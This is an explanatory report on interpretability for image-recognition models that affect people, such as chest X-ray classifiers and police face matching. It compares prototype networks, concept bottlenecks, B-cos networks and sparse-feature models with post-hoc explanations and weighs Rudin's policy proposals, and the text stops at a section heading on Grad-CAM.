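# Interpretability requirements for image-recognition models that affect people, and their cost in accuracy

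## How image-recognition models decide, and what it means to understand them

An image-recognition model is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, a score or a list of likely matches. Nearly all current models are deep neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic. Their settings, called weights, come from training on many labelled examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use them to flag possible disease on scans, police use them to search for a face in a database, and driving systems use them to find pedestrians. Researchers call a model a black box when its computation is too complex for a person to follow, or when its owner keeps it secret. Engineers, doctors, lawyers and regulators disagree about what the makers and users of a black box owe the people it affects, and about how much less accurate, if at all, a more understandable model would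 be.

### One X-ray, step by step

Most of these models have two main parts, as Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*. A backbone turns the image into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier head turns the features into a result. One example is CheXNet, a 2017 network that scores a chest X-ray for 14 findings such as pneumonia and hernia. Strick, Garcia Padilla and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it in *An Open-Source Reproduction and Enhancement of CheXNet for Chest X-ray Disease Classification*, using a public collection of over 100,000 X-rays. Their program first shrinks each image to 224 by 224 pixels, which leaves about 50,000 brightness values.

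CheXNet's backbone is DenseNet-121, a convolutional network. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, often three by three, across the image. At each position it multiplies the values under the grid by the weights and adds the products. The sums form a map with high values wherever a certain pattern, such as an edge, occurs. Later layers do the same to the maps from earlier layers, so they respond to larger and more complex patterns. In the design described in *Convolutional Networks with Dense Connectivity* (2020), the maps shrink in stages from 112 by 112 positions to 7 by 7. The network then averages each map into a single number. These averages are the features, and averaging largely discards where on the film a pattern was.

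The vision transformer in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) instead cuts the picture into square patches, 196 of them for a 224-pixel image with 16-pixel patches, and converts each patch into a list of numbers with a tag for its position. An extra list, the class token, represents the whole image. In every layer, self-attention updates each list with a weighted mixture of all the others, so even opposite corners of the image can influence each other from the first layer. After the last layer, the class token holds the features. A transformer has to learn nearly all spatial relations from data, whereas a convolutional network is designed to treat neighbouring pixels as important. Strick and colleagues tried a vision transformer on their X-rays and it did about as well as their copy of CheXNet, which they attributed partly to having too few images.

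For each finding, the classifier head multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the products. The total is a raw score called a logit, z. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it into a probability, so a logit of 0 becomes 0.5 and a logit of 2 becomes 0.88. *MedSAM-based lung masking for multi-label chest X-ray classification* (2025) follows this scheme, with a separate logit for each abnormality. The probabilities need not add up to one, since a patient can have several abnormalities at once. A sample output in *TorchXRayVision* (2021), a software library for X-ray models, gives 0.36 for atelectasis (partly collapsed lung), 0.72 for consolidation and 0.90 for infiltration.

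To turn a probability into a decision, somebody has to choose a threshold above which the software raises a flag. Strick and colleagues used 0.5 for every finding in their CheXNet copy. For hernia, the copy had an AUC of 0.925, meaning that it would score a random X-ray with a hernia above a random one without about 92 times in 100. Yet its F1 score, which combines the share of flags that are right with the share of cases flagged, was zero because it did not correctly flag a single hernia. An improved version with a separate threshold for each disease raised the average F1 from 0.08 to 0.39, though its training had also changed, so the thresholds alone cannot explain the gain. *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction* (2020) found that the best threshold also differed from one dataset to another. An explanation of the network alone therefore leaves out a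 choice that a person made and that may determine what happens to the patient.

A doctor then reads the flag and decides whether to order a CT scan. These decisions already affect patients. *AI-Assisted Routine Chest X-Rays May Expand Opportunities for Lung Cancer Detection* (Cipriano, 2026) reports on a multinational study in which AI-assisted analysis of nearly 500,000 routine X-rays found 209 undiagnosed cancers.

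### Why the weights are not a reason

Anyone who has the model file can inspect all of this arithmetic, but inspecting it does not explain why the model flagged this patient. DenseNet-121 has 8 million parameters, according to *Comparison and Benchmarking of AI Models and Frameworks on Mobile Devices* (2020), and the smallest transformer that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe has 86 million. A radiologist's reason picks out a few facts ("there are no lung markings beyond this line") and connects them to a conclusion by a rule that a colleague can check on other films. By contrast, a single weight deep in the network multiplies a value that already depends on a great many other weights, and it contributes to the scores for every finding in every patient, so it does not connect specific facts to a conclusion.

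Understanding a model also requires knowing how its parts combine. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) imagine a model in which one part computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. Someone who understands both parts still does not know whether the model adds the two risks or multiplies them. Merry and colleagues therefore ask for an explanation of every part and every combination, which is feasible for a small model. They also argue that size and structure matter more than the type of model, so a sparse neural network may pass their test while a large regression fails. For image models, Wan and colleagues describe research on the backbone, which makes up the bulk of the network, as still in its early stages and aimed mainly at the top layers.

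### Two cases

This report uses two examples throughout: an X-ray model that advises a doctor and a face-matching system that gives police a possible match.

Face matching also starts with a backbone, but it uses the features to compare faces. The system reduces a photograph of an unknown person, the probe, to a list of numbers called a template. It then compares that template with the stored templates of known people and returns the closest matches, ranked by similarity score. In an example from slides by Grother, who tests face-recognition software at the US standards agency NIST, the system returns eight candidates with scores from 3.142 down to 0.016. A human reviewer looks at all eight if there is no threshold, but a threshold of 3.0 leaves only the top one.

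This can work extremely well on good photographs. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), which Britain's Home Office commissioned, covers 3,513 searches for people who were in a database of about 180,000 images. The software ranked the right person first every time, and across a range of thresholds it returned no wrong candidates for people who were not in the database. The photographs used for the searches were sharp and mostly well posed. At a threshold far above that range, the software still found 95.3% of Black men but only 90.2% of Black women, so here too the threshold someone chooses affects who is found.

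The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) alleges that a search with grainy surveillance footage listed Robert Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away, as a possible match for a man suspected of trying to lure a child. Police arrested him, and prosecutors later dropped the charges. A match score measures how close two templates are, and Dillon's lawyers stress that a 93% score does not mean a 93% chance that the candidate is the suspect. If the real culprit is not in the database, every name on the list is wrong, however high the scores. Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU told CBS News that the software produces possible leads and cannot produce matches. In another man's suit, a federal judge in Kentucky held that an uncorroborated AI conclusion cannot justify an arrest, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match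 Proceed* (2026).

The people around each system need to understand different things.

| | X-ray model advising a doctor | Face matching for police |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Which image features drive the scores, and whether any is a shortcut: a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease | Which image conditions, and which groups of people, raise the error rate |
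| Operator | Radiologist: whether to accept this flag for this patient | Officer: what the score means, and what other evidence would confirm or exclude the candidate |
| Auditor | Error rates at the chosen threshold, on patients like the hospital's own | Error rates on the kind of image police really submit, and how officers used the results |
| Affected person | Patient: that a model played a part, what it flagged, and whether a doctor checked | Suspect: that a search took place, with which image and what result, in enough detail to challenge it |

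Much of this has little to do with how the network works internally. According to the lawyers, the officer in Dillon's case had no guidance on judging the quality of a probe image, and the sheriff's office that runs the database did no accuracy audits. They also say that an earlier Jacksonville defendant, Willie Allen Lynch, could not get the records he needed to contest his match. A map of which facial features affected the match would not have provided the guidance, the audits or the records.

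### Transparency, interpretability and explanation

Transparency means that the right people can learn what they need to know about a model, its evidence and its use. Publishing an error rate or telling a suspect about a search improves transparency, but does not make the network easier to understand. Interpretability is a narrower concept, the degree to which a person can understand how a model reaches its outputs. An explanation is an account of an output or of the model's behaviour that someone receives. In a model that is interpretable by design, the explanation is part of the computation, whereas a post-hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure after training.

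Authors do not keep to these meanings. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some writers treat interpretability as a precondition of explainability, others treat explainability as the precondition, and some use the words as synonyms, as Wan and colleagues do. Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance*, use "interpretability" for insight into the data and "explainability" for insight into the model's mechanics. It is therefore safer to check how a contract defines "interpretable" before relying on the term.

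Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one decision, such as why the model flagged a particular X-ray for pneumonia. A global explanation, such as a printed decision tree, covers the model's behaviour on all inputs. Wan and colleagues observe that doctors mostly want a local explanation for each patient's result. Local explanations are of limited use to an auditor who has to approve a model for thousands of patients.

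The most important distinction is between an explanation's faithfulness, which is how well it matches what the model computes, and its plausibility, which is how reasonable it looks to a person. Suppose most pneumonia patients in a hospital's training data were too ill to leave bed, so they were X-rayed with a portable scanner that prints a small mark in the corner of the film. The network learns to predict pneumonia from the mark. A separate program then draws an attribution map, a coloured overlay meant to show how much each region contributed to the prediction. The map highlights the lower left lung, which is plausible because a radiologist would look there. But blanking out the mark lowers the pneumonia score from 0.9 to 0.2, while blanking out the lung hardly changes it, so the explanation is unfaithful. A doctor who believes it will trust the model more, for a bad reason. Strick and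 colleagues offer such maps in their public X-ray app to help radiologists and patients understand the model's reasoning, but report no test of whether the maps are faithful.

Merry and colleagues point out that a model can be fully explainable and still be wrong about the world, so a faithful explanation can describe a bad model.

### Making the requirement testable

No model could be shown to fail a requirement that says only "The model must be interpretable". Vonderhaar and colleagues call interpretability "an immeasurable requirement" and propose requiring records instead, namely the training data, the processing steps and the fitted function. This works for a simple linear regression, which they reproduced in a spreadsheet from its records. For more complex models, they concede that a person can no longer simulate the model's behaviour from the records. An inspector could then confirm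 that the records exist without learning whether anyone understands the model.

The bare sentence lacks an audience, a task and a measure. Merry and colleagues define an explanation relative to an audience, a language and a purpose. The template in *In Terms of Explainability* (2026) has similar blanks for a target group, a context and the thing that needs explaining. Obaidi, Droste and colleagues (2026), in *From Quality Properties to Practice*, add the form of the explanation, its level of detail and the criteria for checking it. One requirement in their study was for explanations that would make a mathematics app's interface "easier to understand". It did not specify which parts were hard, when to explain them or how to verify success, and developers gave it the lowest rating for implementability of all the tool-assisted requirements.

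Researchers disagree about how to measure interpretability. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, would judge it by the concrete decisions it makes possible outside interpretability research. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, argue that existing definitions give no guidance on how to build an interpretable model, and *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) proposes formal properties that an engineer can verify in the model itself. Formal checks are easy to repeat and need no volunteers, but they cannot establish that a particular radiologist understood anything. Zhong is surely right that a recipient's understanding is an empirical question, so interpretability tests for models whose output affects people have to include human participants.

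For the X-ray case, the requirement might become:

> When the model flags a possible pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), the screen shall show the radiologist an explanation beside the probability. A trial shall use 200 archived X-rays that the model flagged, 100 of them wrongly. Radiologists who see the explanation shall reject at least 15 percentage points more of the wrong flags than radiologists who see only the probability, and at most 2 points more of the correct flags.

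The audience is the radiologist, the task is to accept or reject a flag, and the measure is the difference in rejection rates. The numbers are illustrative, and a hospital would set its own based on the harm of a missed case and of a false alarm. This version tests usefulness but not faithfulness. Obaidi and colleagues advise writing a separate requirement for each goal, so faithfulness needs its own. For example, it could require that blanking out the highlighted region lower the score more than blanking out an equal area elsewhere.

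### Four views of what people are owed

Some researchers hold that a model whose outputs affect people should be interpretable by design, for example by comparing parts of an image with stored training examples (prototypes) or by predicting named attributes before the diagnosis (a concept bottleneck). Others prefer to use the most accurate network available and explain its outputs after training, with attribution maps and similar tools. Sceptics of both approaches argue that patients and suspects need rigorous proof that the model performs well in the conditions where people use it, far more than they need an explanation of how it works. Advocates of disclosure argue that the person affected should learn enough about the model, its evidence and its use to contest the decision.

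## The case for models that are interpretable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known argument for models that are interpretable by design in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018). She uses "explanation" as most researchers did at the time, to mean a second model that imitates the black box. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. If the imitation matched the black box completely, the two would be the same model, and a hospital could use the imitation instead. So if the black box is still needed, the explanation must differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box for 90% of patients is wrong for the other 10%, and the doctor does not know which patients those are.

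An imitation of a model can match its outputs closely and still misrepresent how it works. Rudin describes a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in her data, so an imitation that uses race could reproduce the predictions fairly well. An explanation based on the imitation would therefore cite race, which the original model never uses.

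This argument does not apply to attribution maps, because they do not imitate the model's predictions. Rudin's objection to them is that they show which part of an image a network uses but not how it uses it. She gives the example of a photograph of a Siberian husky, for which the map of the evidence for "husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". The map therefore cannot explain the label "husky", and researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this problem. Similarly, a bright patch over the lower left lung in a map of an X-ray could mean that the network is responding to pneumonia, a tumour or the edge of a rib.

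Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. Her argument shows that an explanation simpler than the model is incomplete, but an incomplete explanation can still be true, as when a radiologist mentions only two of the six signs she noticed. The omission does harm only if the missing part mattered. Rudin's practical point still holds, because the person reading the explanation usually cannot tell whether something important was left out.

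Rudin's alternative is a model "constrained in model form" so that people can follow it. The constraint depends on the field. For images, she starts from how experts explain a picture to each other, by pointing at parts and saying why they matter. She denies that such constraints must reduce accuracy. A finite dataset usually allows many different models that perform about equally well, which she calls a Rashomon set, and a large set probably contains at least one that people can understand. This argument justifies looking for such a model but doesn't prove that one exists, and she admits that one may be hard to find. Her evidence is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, such as age and number of arrests. For images, she claims only that some forms of interpretability need not reduce accuracy.

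### Prototypes: ProtoPNet

Chen, Li, Rudin and colleagues (2018) built a network called ProtoPNet on this idea in *This Looks Like That*. It classifies a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. The researchers tested it on photographs of 200 bird species.

The backbone can be an ordinary one, such as the DenseNet-121 in CheXNet. It turns a 224-pixel photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each holding a list of 128 to 512 numbers. CheXNet averages this grid away, but ProtoPNet keeps all 49 lists, which Chen and colleagues call patches. It also stores ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all, and each prototype is a list of the same length as a patch. For every prototype the network computes the squared distance d² to every patch, by subtracting the two lists entry by entry, squaring the differences and adding them up. It then converts each distance into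 a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

Here ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If ε were 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 would give a similarity of 0.7, one of 0.012 would give 4.4, and one of 0.0014 would give 6.5. The network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores for each prototype, so that score measures how strongly the prototype's part appears anywhere in the picture.

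In one example, the photograph shows a red-bellied woodpecker. The network compares it with ten stored prototypes for that species. The bird's head scores 6.499 for similarity to a stored head, and its wing scores 4.392 for similarity to a stored wing. The network multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results to get the logit for the species. The weights start training at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. If the woodpecker's own weights stayed at 1, the head and wing would contribute 10.891 points, and the other eight woodpecker prototypes would add theirs. The network calculates a total for each of the 200 species in the same way, so anyone can check the addition that puts the woodpecker highest.

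Early in training, the prototypes are lists of numbers that correspond to no picture. Training pulls each image towards at least one prototype of its own species and pushes it away from those of other species. The program then replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from any training image of the same species, a step called projection. The "woodpecker head" is now the list of numbers computed from one part of a real photograph, so a person can look at that part. Chen and colleagues prove that if projection moves the prototypes only a little, it does not change predictions that the network made correctly and with a clear margin. Finally, the program readjusts the weights, pushing the negative ones towards zero so that the network relies less on reasoning of the form "this is a woodpecker because it does not look like a gull".

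This addresses the problem of the husky and the flute, because a ProtoPNet would have to show the parts of flutes that it had matched to the dog to explain the label "flute".

But only the scoring sheet can be inspected. The similarity scores come from the backbone, which is still opaque, and most of the criticism concerns these scores. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 papers on such models in *This looks like what?* and point out that a score does not show whether two patches match in colour, shape or texture. Sometimes people can see no match at all. In one example they reproduce, a related model called ProtoTree gave similarity scores of 0.960 to 0.993, out of a maximum of 1, to pairs that may not look alike to a human observer. A radiologist who reads "this shadow looks like that pneumonia" and sees no resemblance cannot tell whether the network has detected something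 subtle or something irrelevant.

The heatmaps meant to show the matching part can also highlight the wrong place. ProtoPNet makes them by stretching the 7-by-7 grid over the photograph, as if each position described only the 32-by-32-pixel square beneath it. In a deep convolutional network, each position depends on a much larger area. A scanner mark in the corner of the film could therefore contribute to the score of a box over the lower lung. Elhadri and colleagues describe a benchmark that tests for this by altering the background and measuring how much the prototype scores change.

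Some prototypes also capture irrelevant features. Early models often learned pieces of background, and a skin-lesion model learned a prototype for coloured patches that appeared only in images of benign lesions. The patches were a shortcut, but the prototype let people see it. Training the same model again on the same data can produce different prototypes, which makes it harder to treat them as the reasons for a diagnosis.

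Researchers have proposed fixes for nearly all of these faults. ProtoConcepts shows several training patches for each prototype so viewers can work out what they share, and LucidPPN scores colour separately from shape and texture. ProtoPFaith drops the stretched grid and calculates how much each pixel contributed to a match. Another method penalises the model during training if the heatmap changes when everything outside the highlighted part is masked. ProtoPDebug lets people flag misleading prototypes and retrains the model to avoid them, although this feedback can lower accuracy when the useful features are not the ones people expect. Elhadri and colleagues found no work in their collection that addressed safety and use in practice. Most of these models also assign one label to a small image, whereas a chest X-ray can show several diseases and medical images often have millions of pixels.

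*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) changed the design more radically. Instead of learning prototypes, its network gives each class a few fixed axes at right angles to all the others, and trains the backbone to line images up with them. The axes share a fixed total of activation at every grid position, so one spot cannot strongly support several parts at once. This design removes the projection step and reduces training to a single stage. But the axes are not tied to training photographs, so the user sees where the evidence is without seeing what it resembles. Part of Rudin's complaint about attribution maps therefore applies here too. Carretero and colleagues call the highlighted patch the exact evidence for a score, but they locate it by rescaling grid coordinates, so their method has the same problem with location as ProtoPNet.

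### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck explains its predictions in words, while ProtoPNet uses pictures. One part of the model, g, scores the image x on a list of named concepts, and another part, f, computes the class from those scores alone. Jiang, Mehta and colleagues (2025) write the prediction as ŷ = f(g(x)) in *Enhancing Interpretable Image Classification Through LLM Agents and Conditional Concept Bottleneck Models*. In most versions f is a weighted sum, so each concept contributes its score multiplied by its weight.

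A user who spots a wrong concept can change it and recompute the answer. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from skin-lesion images. The model wrongly detected "clustered blue-gray ovoid nests" and predicted basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Setting that concept to zero changed the prediction to the correct class. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the concept scores 2.0 and has a weight of 1.5 for carcinoma, so it contributes 3.0 points. The other concepts give carcinoma 0.5 points and the correct class 2.8, so carcinoma wins by 3.5 to 2.8. Setting the concept to zero lowers carcinoma's total to 0.5, and the correct class wins.

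Corrections do not always help. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested several designs on an artificial task about robots, where the researchers knew the true concepts. It reports that most models became more accurate after users corrected well-chosen concepts, but that corrections could make them less accurate when a program had picked the concepts. One model gained little because, for concepts that its detector could not recognise, it had learned almost the same internal code for "present" and "absent", so changing one to the other had almost no effect on the rest of the model.

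The original design needs people to label every concept in the training images, which is expensive. Later versions often get a list of concepts from a language model, then use a vision-language model such as CLIP to score how well each phrase fits the image. CLIP makes this comparison possible by placing images and phrases in a shared space. The lists can include odd concepts, such as "warm to the touch", which De Santis and colleagues found in a list for photographs of skin.

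A more serious problem is leakage, where concept scores carry information unrelated to their names. Jiang and colleagues replaced the concepts with 512 random words, and the models could still reach high accuracy. Such a model looks fine if judged by accuracy alone, even though nobody would accept a list of random words as the reason for a diagnosis.

Simple algebra explains how this is possible. Suppose the backbone produces two features, a and b, and the bottleneck converts them into two meaningless scores, s = a + 2b and t = 3a − b. The classifier can recover the original features, since a = (s + 2t)/7 and b = (3s − t)/7, and classify the image as if the bottleneck were not there. The CLIP backbone in Jiang and colleagues' test gives each image a list of 512 numbers, so 512 random words can preserve more or less all the information in it. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On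 the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove that fewer can be enough. Under their assumptions, if the features vary in only m independent directions, m random scores allow exact recovery.

Leakage also undermines the correction of concepts. Suppose a doctor sets the score for "blue-gray nests" to zero, intending to remove only one false observation. If that score also carries other information about the lesion, she removes that too, and if other scores carry information about the nests, some of it remains.

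Allowing only a few concepts per decision keeps the scores from storing the whole list of features, but De Santis and colleagues show that this remedy can still fail when the concept labels reveal the class. One earlier method marked a concept as present only in images of the classes to which it had assigned that concept. A word marked as present only in pictures of cardinals is another name for "cardinal", so the method came close to black-box accuracy on the bird photographs even with random words and one or two concepts per prediction. When the researchers instead labelled each concept across all images, accuracy dropped for both random and real concepts, and real concepts came out slightly ahead when the model could use only a few.

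De Santis and colleagues' own model takes its concepts from the backbone. A sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses features as a long list with few active entries, separates candidate concepts. GPT-4.1 names each candidate from the images that activate it most, and labels up to about 1,000 images per concept to train the bottleneck. With about five concepts per decision, the model's concepts beat random words, but with ten or more the advantage largely disappeared. De Santis and colleagues concede that random words still do much better than chance and that "the concept prediction remains a black-box".

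*Concept Flow Models* (2026) limits the damage differently, by splitting the decision into a hierarchy with separate concepts at each step, which made random concepts less useful than in a flat list. Jiang and colleagues instead had a language model identify concepts that can never occur with a given class, then blocked those concepts from supporting that class. Without the block, accuracy on one set of everyday images rose from 74.6% to 77.0%, but their interpretability score fell from 79.3% to 39.6%. Another language model produced that score by judging whether the listed concepts suit the class, so the score cannot show whether the concept detector responds to the right thing in the picture.

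Schmalwasser and colleagues want to test the concepts directly. They identify two ways a concept can go wrong even without leakage. The model may have learned it from images that look different from those it is later used on, or the program that labelled the concepts may have made consistent mistakes, such as always marking "sky" and "clouds" together. Consistent mistakes do not cancel out as random ones tend to. To detect a mismatch between the two collections of images, they propose training a simple classifier to tell them apart. If it succeeds easily, the concept scores are likely to be less reliable. A hospital could run this check on its own X-rays without labelling a single concept.

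### B-cos networks

B-cos networks have neither prototypes nor named concepts. Their constraint is on the individual neuron. An ordinary neuron, the unit that computes one weighted sum, can give a large total because its inputs match the pattern of the weights or merely because they are large. Böhle (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaced it with a neuron that also takes account of the quality of the match:

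output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

The first factor is the ordinary weighted sum, with the weights scaled to a total length of 1. The cosine is 1 when the inputs have the same pattern as the weights and 0 when they have nothing in common. With B set to 2, a neuron whose inputs match at 0.9 passes on 90% of its sum, and one whose inputs match at 0.2 passes on only 20%. *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023) describes how larger values of B suppress poor matches further. During training, the surest way for a neuron to score high is for its weights to resemble the patterns it detects.

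A neuron with two input pixels shows how such a network reduces to one linear map per image. If the pixels have brightness 4 and 3 and the weights are 0.6 and 0.8, the ordinary sum is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96. The neuron outputs their product, 4.608. An ordinary neuron with weights of 0.576 and 0.768 would give the same result for this image, and each pixel would contribute 2.304. Every neuron in a layer can be rewritten this way, which turns the layer into a fixed table of weights for that image. Multiplying the tables of all the layers gives a single table, W(x), and the network's output is W(x) times x. The row for pneumonia holds a weight for every pixel value. The products of these weights and their pixel values add up exactly to the pneumonia score and, drawn as an image, form a contribution map.

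Many ordinary networks can be rewritten in a similar way, but *B-cos GNNs* (2026) notes that their weights for a given image need not align with anything in it, so a map of those weights is hard to read.

B-cos networks fall between the two options in Rudin's argument. The map accounts exactly for the score of one image, but it cannot replace the network, because each image needs its own map and only the network can produce it. The map is therefore more useful to a doctor with one patient than to an auditor who wants a general rule. It also does not explain why the network produced these weights for this image. Blanking out a region that contributed two points changes the weights as well as the pixels, so the score may not fall by two.

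Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, tested the design on chest X-rays and found a grid pattern across the explanation maps, which faithfully reflected the network's computation. Convolutional backbones shrink their feature maps by keeping every second position, which can turn fine detail into false coarse stripes. Arya and colleagues removed most of the grid by filtering out fine detail before each reduction. They report that over half of the high-confidence activation then fell inside the boxes that annotators had drawn around the disease, although the boxes covered only 11.65% of the image. This overlap is evidence that the maps are plausible, but a good deal of activation still fell outside the boxes. On one dataset, the filtered networks were about two percentage points less accurate than the ordinary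 network but detected many more of the pneumonia cases.

### A few features per class

An auditor who wants a general rule may prefer a model that describes each class by a short list of features. The Quadratic Programming Enhanced Model (QPM) does this by starting with an ordinary trained network and cutting down its last layer. *CHiQPM* (Norrenbrock, Kaiser and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends the method. An optimisation program chooses a small number of features, typically 50 out of hundreds or thousands, and assigns the same number to each class, usually five or fewer. It favours features that correlate with the class, differ from the other chosen features, and respond to a small area of the image. QPM then retrains the network with the assignment fixed, so that the features adapt to the classes that share them. Every weight is either 1 or 0, so the score for a class is the sum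 of its assigned features.

A person can therefore compare two classes directly. In a CHiQPM with 30 features and three per class, the Shiny Cowbird and the Bronzed Cowbird differ in a single feature, which responds to the Bronzed Cowbird's red eye. CHiQPM adds a rule to the optimisation so that similar classes more often share all but one feature. It can also return a group of classes instead of a single answer. For a photograph of a Bronzed Cowbird whose eye was pale and hard to see, the eye feature barely responded, so the model returned a group of black birds that included the right one. Norrenbrock and colleagues calibrate the size of such groups on separate images so that the groups contain the right answer at a chosen rate. The guarantee holds on average over similar images, so the group for a particular patient's image could still omit the right answer.

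*DINO-QPM* (Zimmermann, Norrenbrock and Rosenhahn, 2026) applies the method to DINOv2, a large vision transformer, without retraining it. A small added network converts the transformer's patch features into 50 new ones, and each bird species is assigned five of them. Brewer's Blackbird and the Rusty Blackbird share four of their five. A feature that responds to the beak helps to tell them apart, and ornithologists also use the beak.

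Norrenbrock and colleagues prefer shared features to prototypes because people often cannot predict which patches a prototype network will treat as similar. Their own features have a related weakness, because nothing in the training attaches a word such as "beak" to a feature. A person chooses the word after looking at some heatmaps, and the feature may respond to something else in the same place or to several things at once. The feature's location is also uncertain. Zimmermann and colleagues ignore DINOv2's class token because nobody can trace it to a part of the image, but self-attention has already mixed information from the whole image into every patch. Each feature in a five-item list therefore still needs testing, even though the list is easy to read.

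None of this work deals with police face searches. The four designs, as tested, score each image against a fixed list of classes, such as bird species or diseases, while a face search compares people who were not in the network's training data.

### Rudin's two policy proposals

Rudin does not expect companies to adopt interpretable models on their own. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its business if its model were a short published rule, and it does not necessarily suffer the consequences of a wrong prediction. She therefore suggests two possible regulations. The stricter one would ban black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Selling a black box anyway could count as false advertising. Developers of interpretable models could receive a lump sum and release their models to the public. She concedes that applying the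 regulation too broadly could drive companies out of areas where machine learning would do good.

Her weaker proposal would require an organisation that introduces a black box to publish how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Buyers could then judge whether the extra accuracy was worth the loss of understanding, and the organisation would at least have to try interpretable methods.

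The ban requires someone to decide which image models count as interpretable, and the random-word results show how badly that could go. A concept bottleneck can match a black box's accuracy and list reasons for its predictions, yet do equally well when those reasons are nonsense. A regulator would need to test for this, for instance by asking the developer to retrain the model with random concepts and show that accuracy falls. Reporting has a different weakness, because a vendor has a strong incentive to train the interpretable alternative carelessly and publish a large accuracy gap. Rudin relies on the fear of criticism to prevent this, but an independent laboratory would be safer. Even so, reporting seems the better starting point for images, because a misleading comparison does less harm than a misguided ban. Reporting can also begin without a law, since a hospital can ask in its contract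 for the accuracy of a prototype or sparse-feature model that uses the same backbone and the same X-rays.

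## The case for explaining an accurate model after training

Supporters of post-hoc explanation would let a hospital use the most accurate network it can get and add explanations for the people who need them, without changing the network's predictions. If a more understandable design is even slightly less accurate, some patients will have a diagnosis missed, whereas a program that only describes the network's predictions cannot make them worse.

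Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) made an early version of this argument in *Grad-CAM*. They wanted to map the evidence for a label in existing networks. An older method, CAM, could draw such maps only after engineers replaced the network's last layers and retrained it. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, the altered network's top label was wrong for 33.4% of images, compared with 30.4% for the original. Grad-CAM worked on the original network, so no accuracy was lost. The comparison covers only one redesign, so it does not establish how much accuracy other interpretable designs would lose.

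The US defence research agency DARPA funded and named the idea through its explainable AI programme, which began in 2017. The programme sought more explainable models "while maintaining a high level of learning performance", according to DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, illustrated the problem with a chart in which deep learning performs best and is least explainable, while decision trees are the reverse. They labelled the chart "notional", and it plots no measurements. The programme funded interpretable models as well as post-hoc methods.

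The programme's lasting contribution was to start from the person who receives the explanation. Gunning and Aha recall that early rule-based systems could print every step of their inference but still did not give users what they needed. In the slides *Explainable AI (XAI)*, Turek, who later ran the programme, distinguishes three groups by what they need. Developers need fine detail to repair a system, end users need help with a decision, and regulators need to see that decisions meet the rules. These different needs favour post-hoc methods, because engineers can attach several kinds of explanation to one network, while a prototype network has only one kind built in.

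### A defence of approximate explanations

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) argues that a post-hoc explanation can be useful even though, as Rudin objects, it only approximates the model. Scientists learn from idealised models that they know to be false, and doctors rely on their colleagues' accounts of how they reached a judgment, although those accounts are often wrong. Hatherley and his co-authors argue that an approximate explanation can still help a doctor predict how the output would change with a different input, and that under some conditions it makes doctor and model more accurate together. It can also give the doctor evidence to justify a decision, especially alongside institutional explanations, which cover why the company made its design choices, what it did to avoid bias and how it worked with the system's intended users.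 Information about the system's reliability and known weaknesses can strengthen that justification.

The comparison with human experts works best when an explanation points the doctor to something she can check. If a map highlights the lower left lung and she finds a real shadow there, she has a good reason to treat the patient, even if the network responded to a scanner mark in the corner of the film. But the next patient may have the mark and no shadow. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge this problem with the example of a manager who rejects a proposal for lack of money when he actually fears for his own role. Lack of money may be a good reason to reject it, but finding the money would not change his mind. In the same way, a post-hoc explanation can justify a decision about one patient without showing how the network will treat another. Predicting that requires an explanation close to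 what the network actually responds to.

Hatherley and colleagues, setting out the critics' case, describe post-hoc methods as reconstructions from a model's past inputs and outputs that match its real reasoning only by chance. This description is too harsh on most methods for images, which use the network's own weights or test the network on altered pictures, although how much they reveal depends on the calculation.

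### Gradients and Grad-CAM

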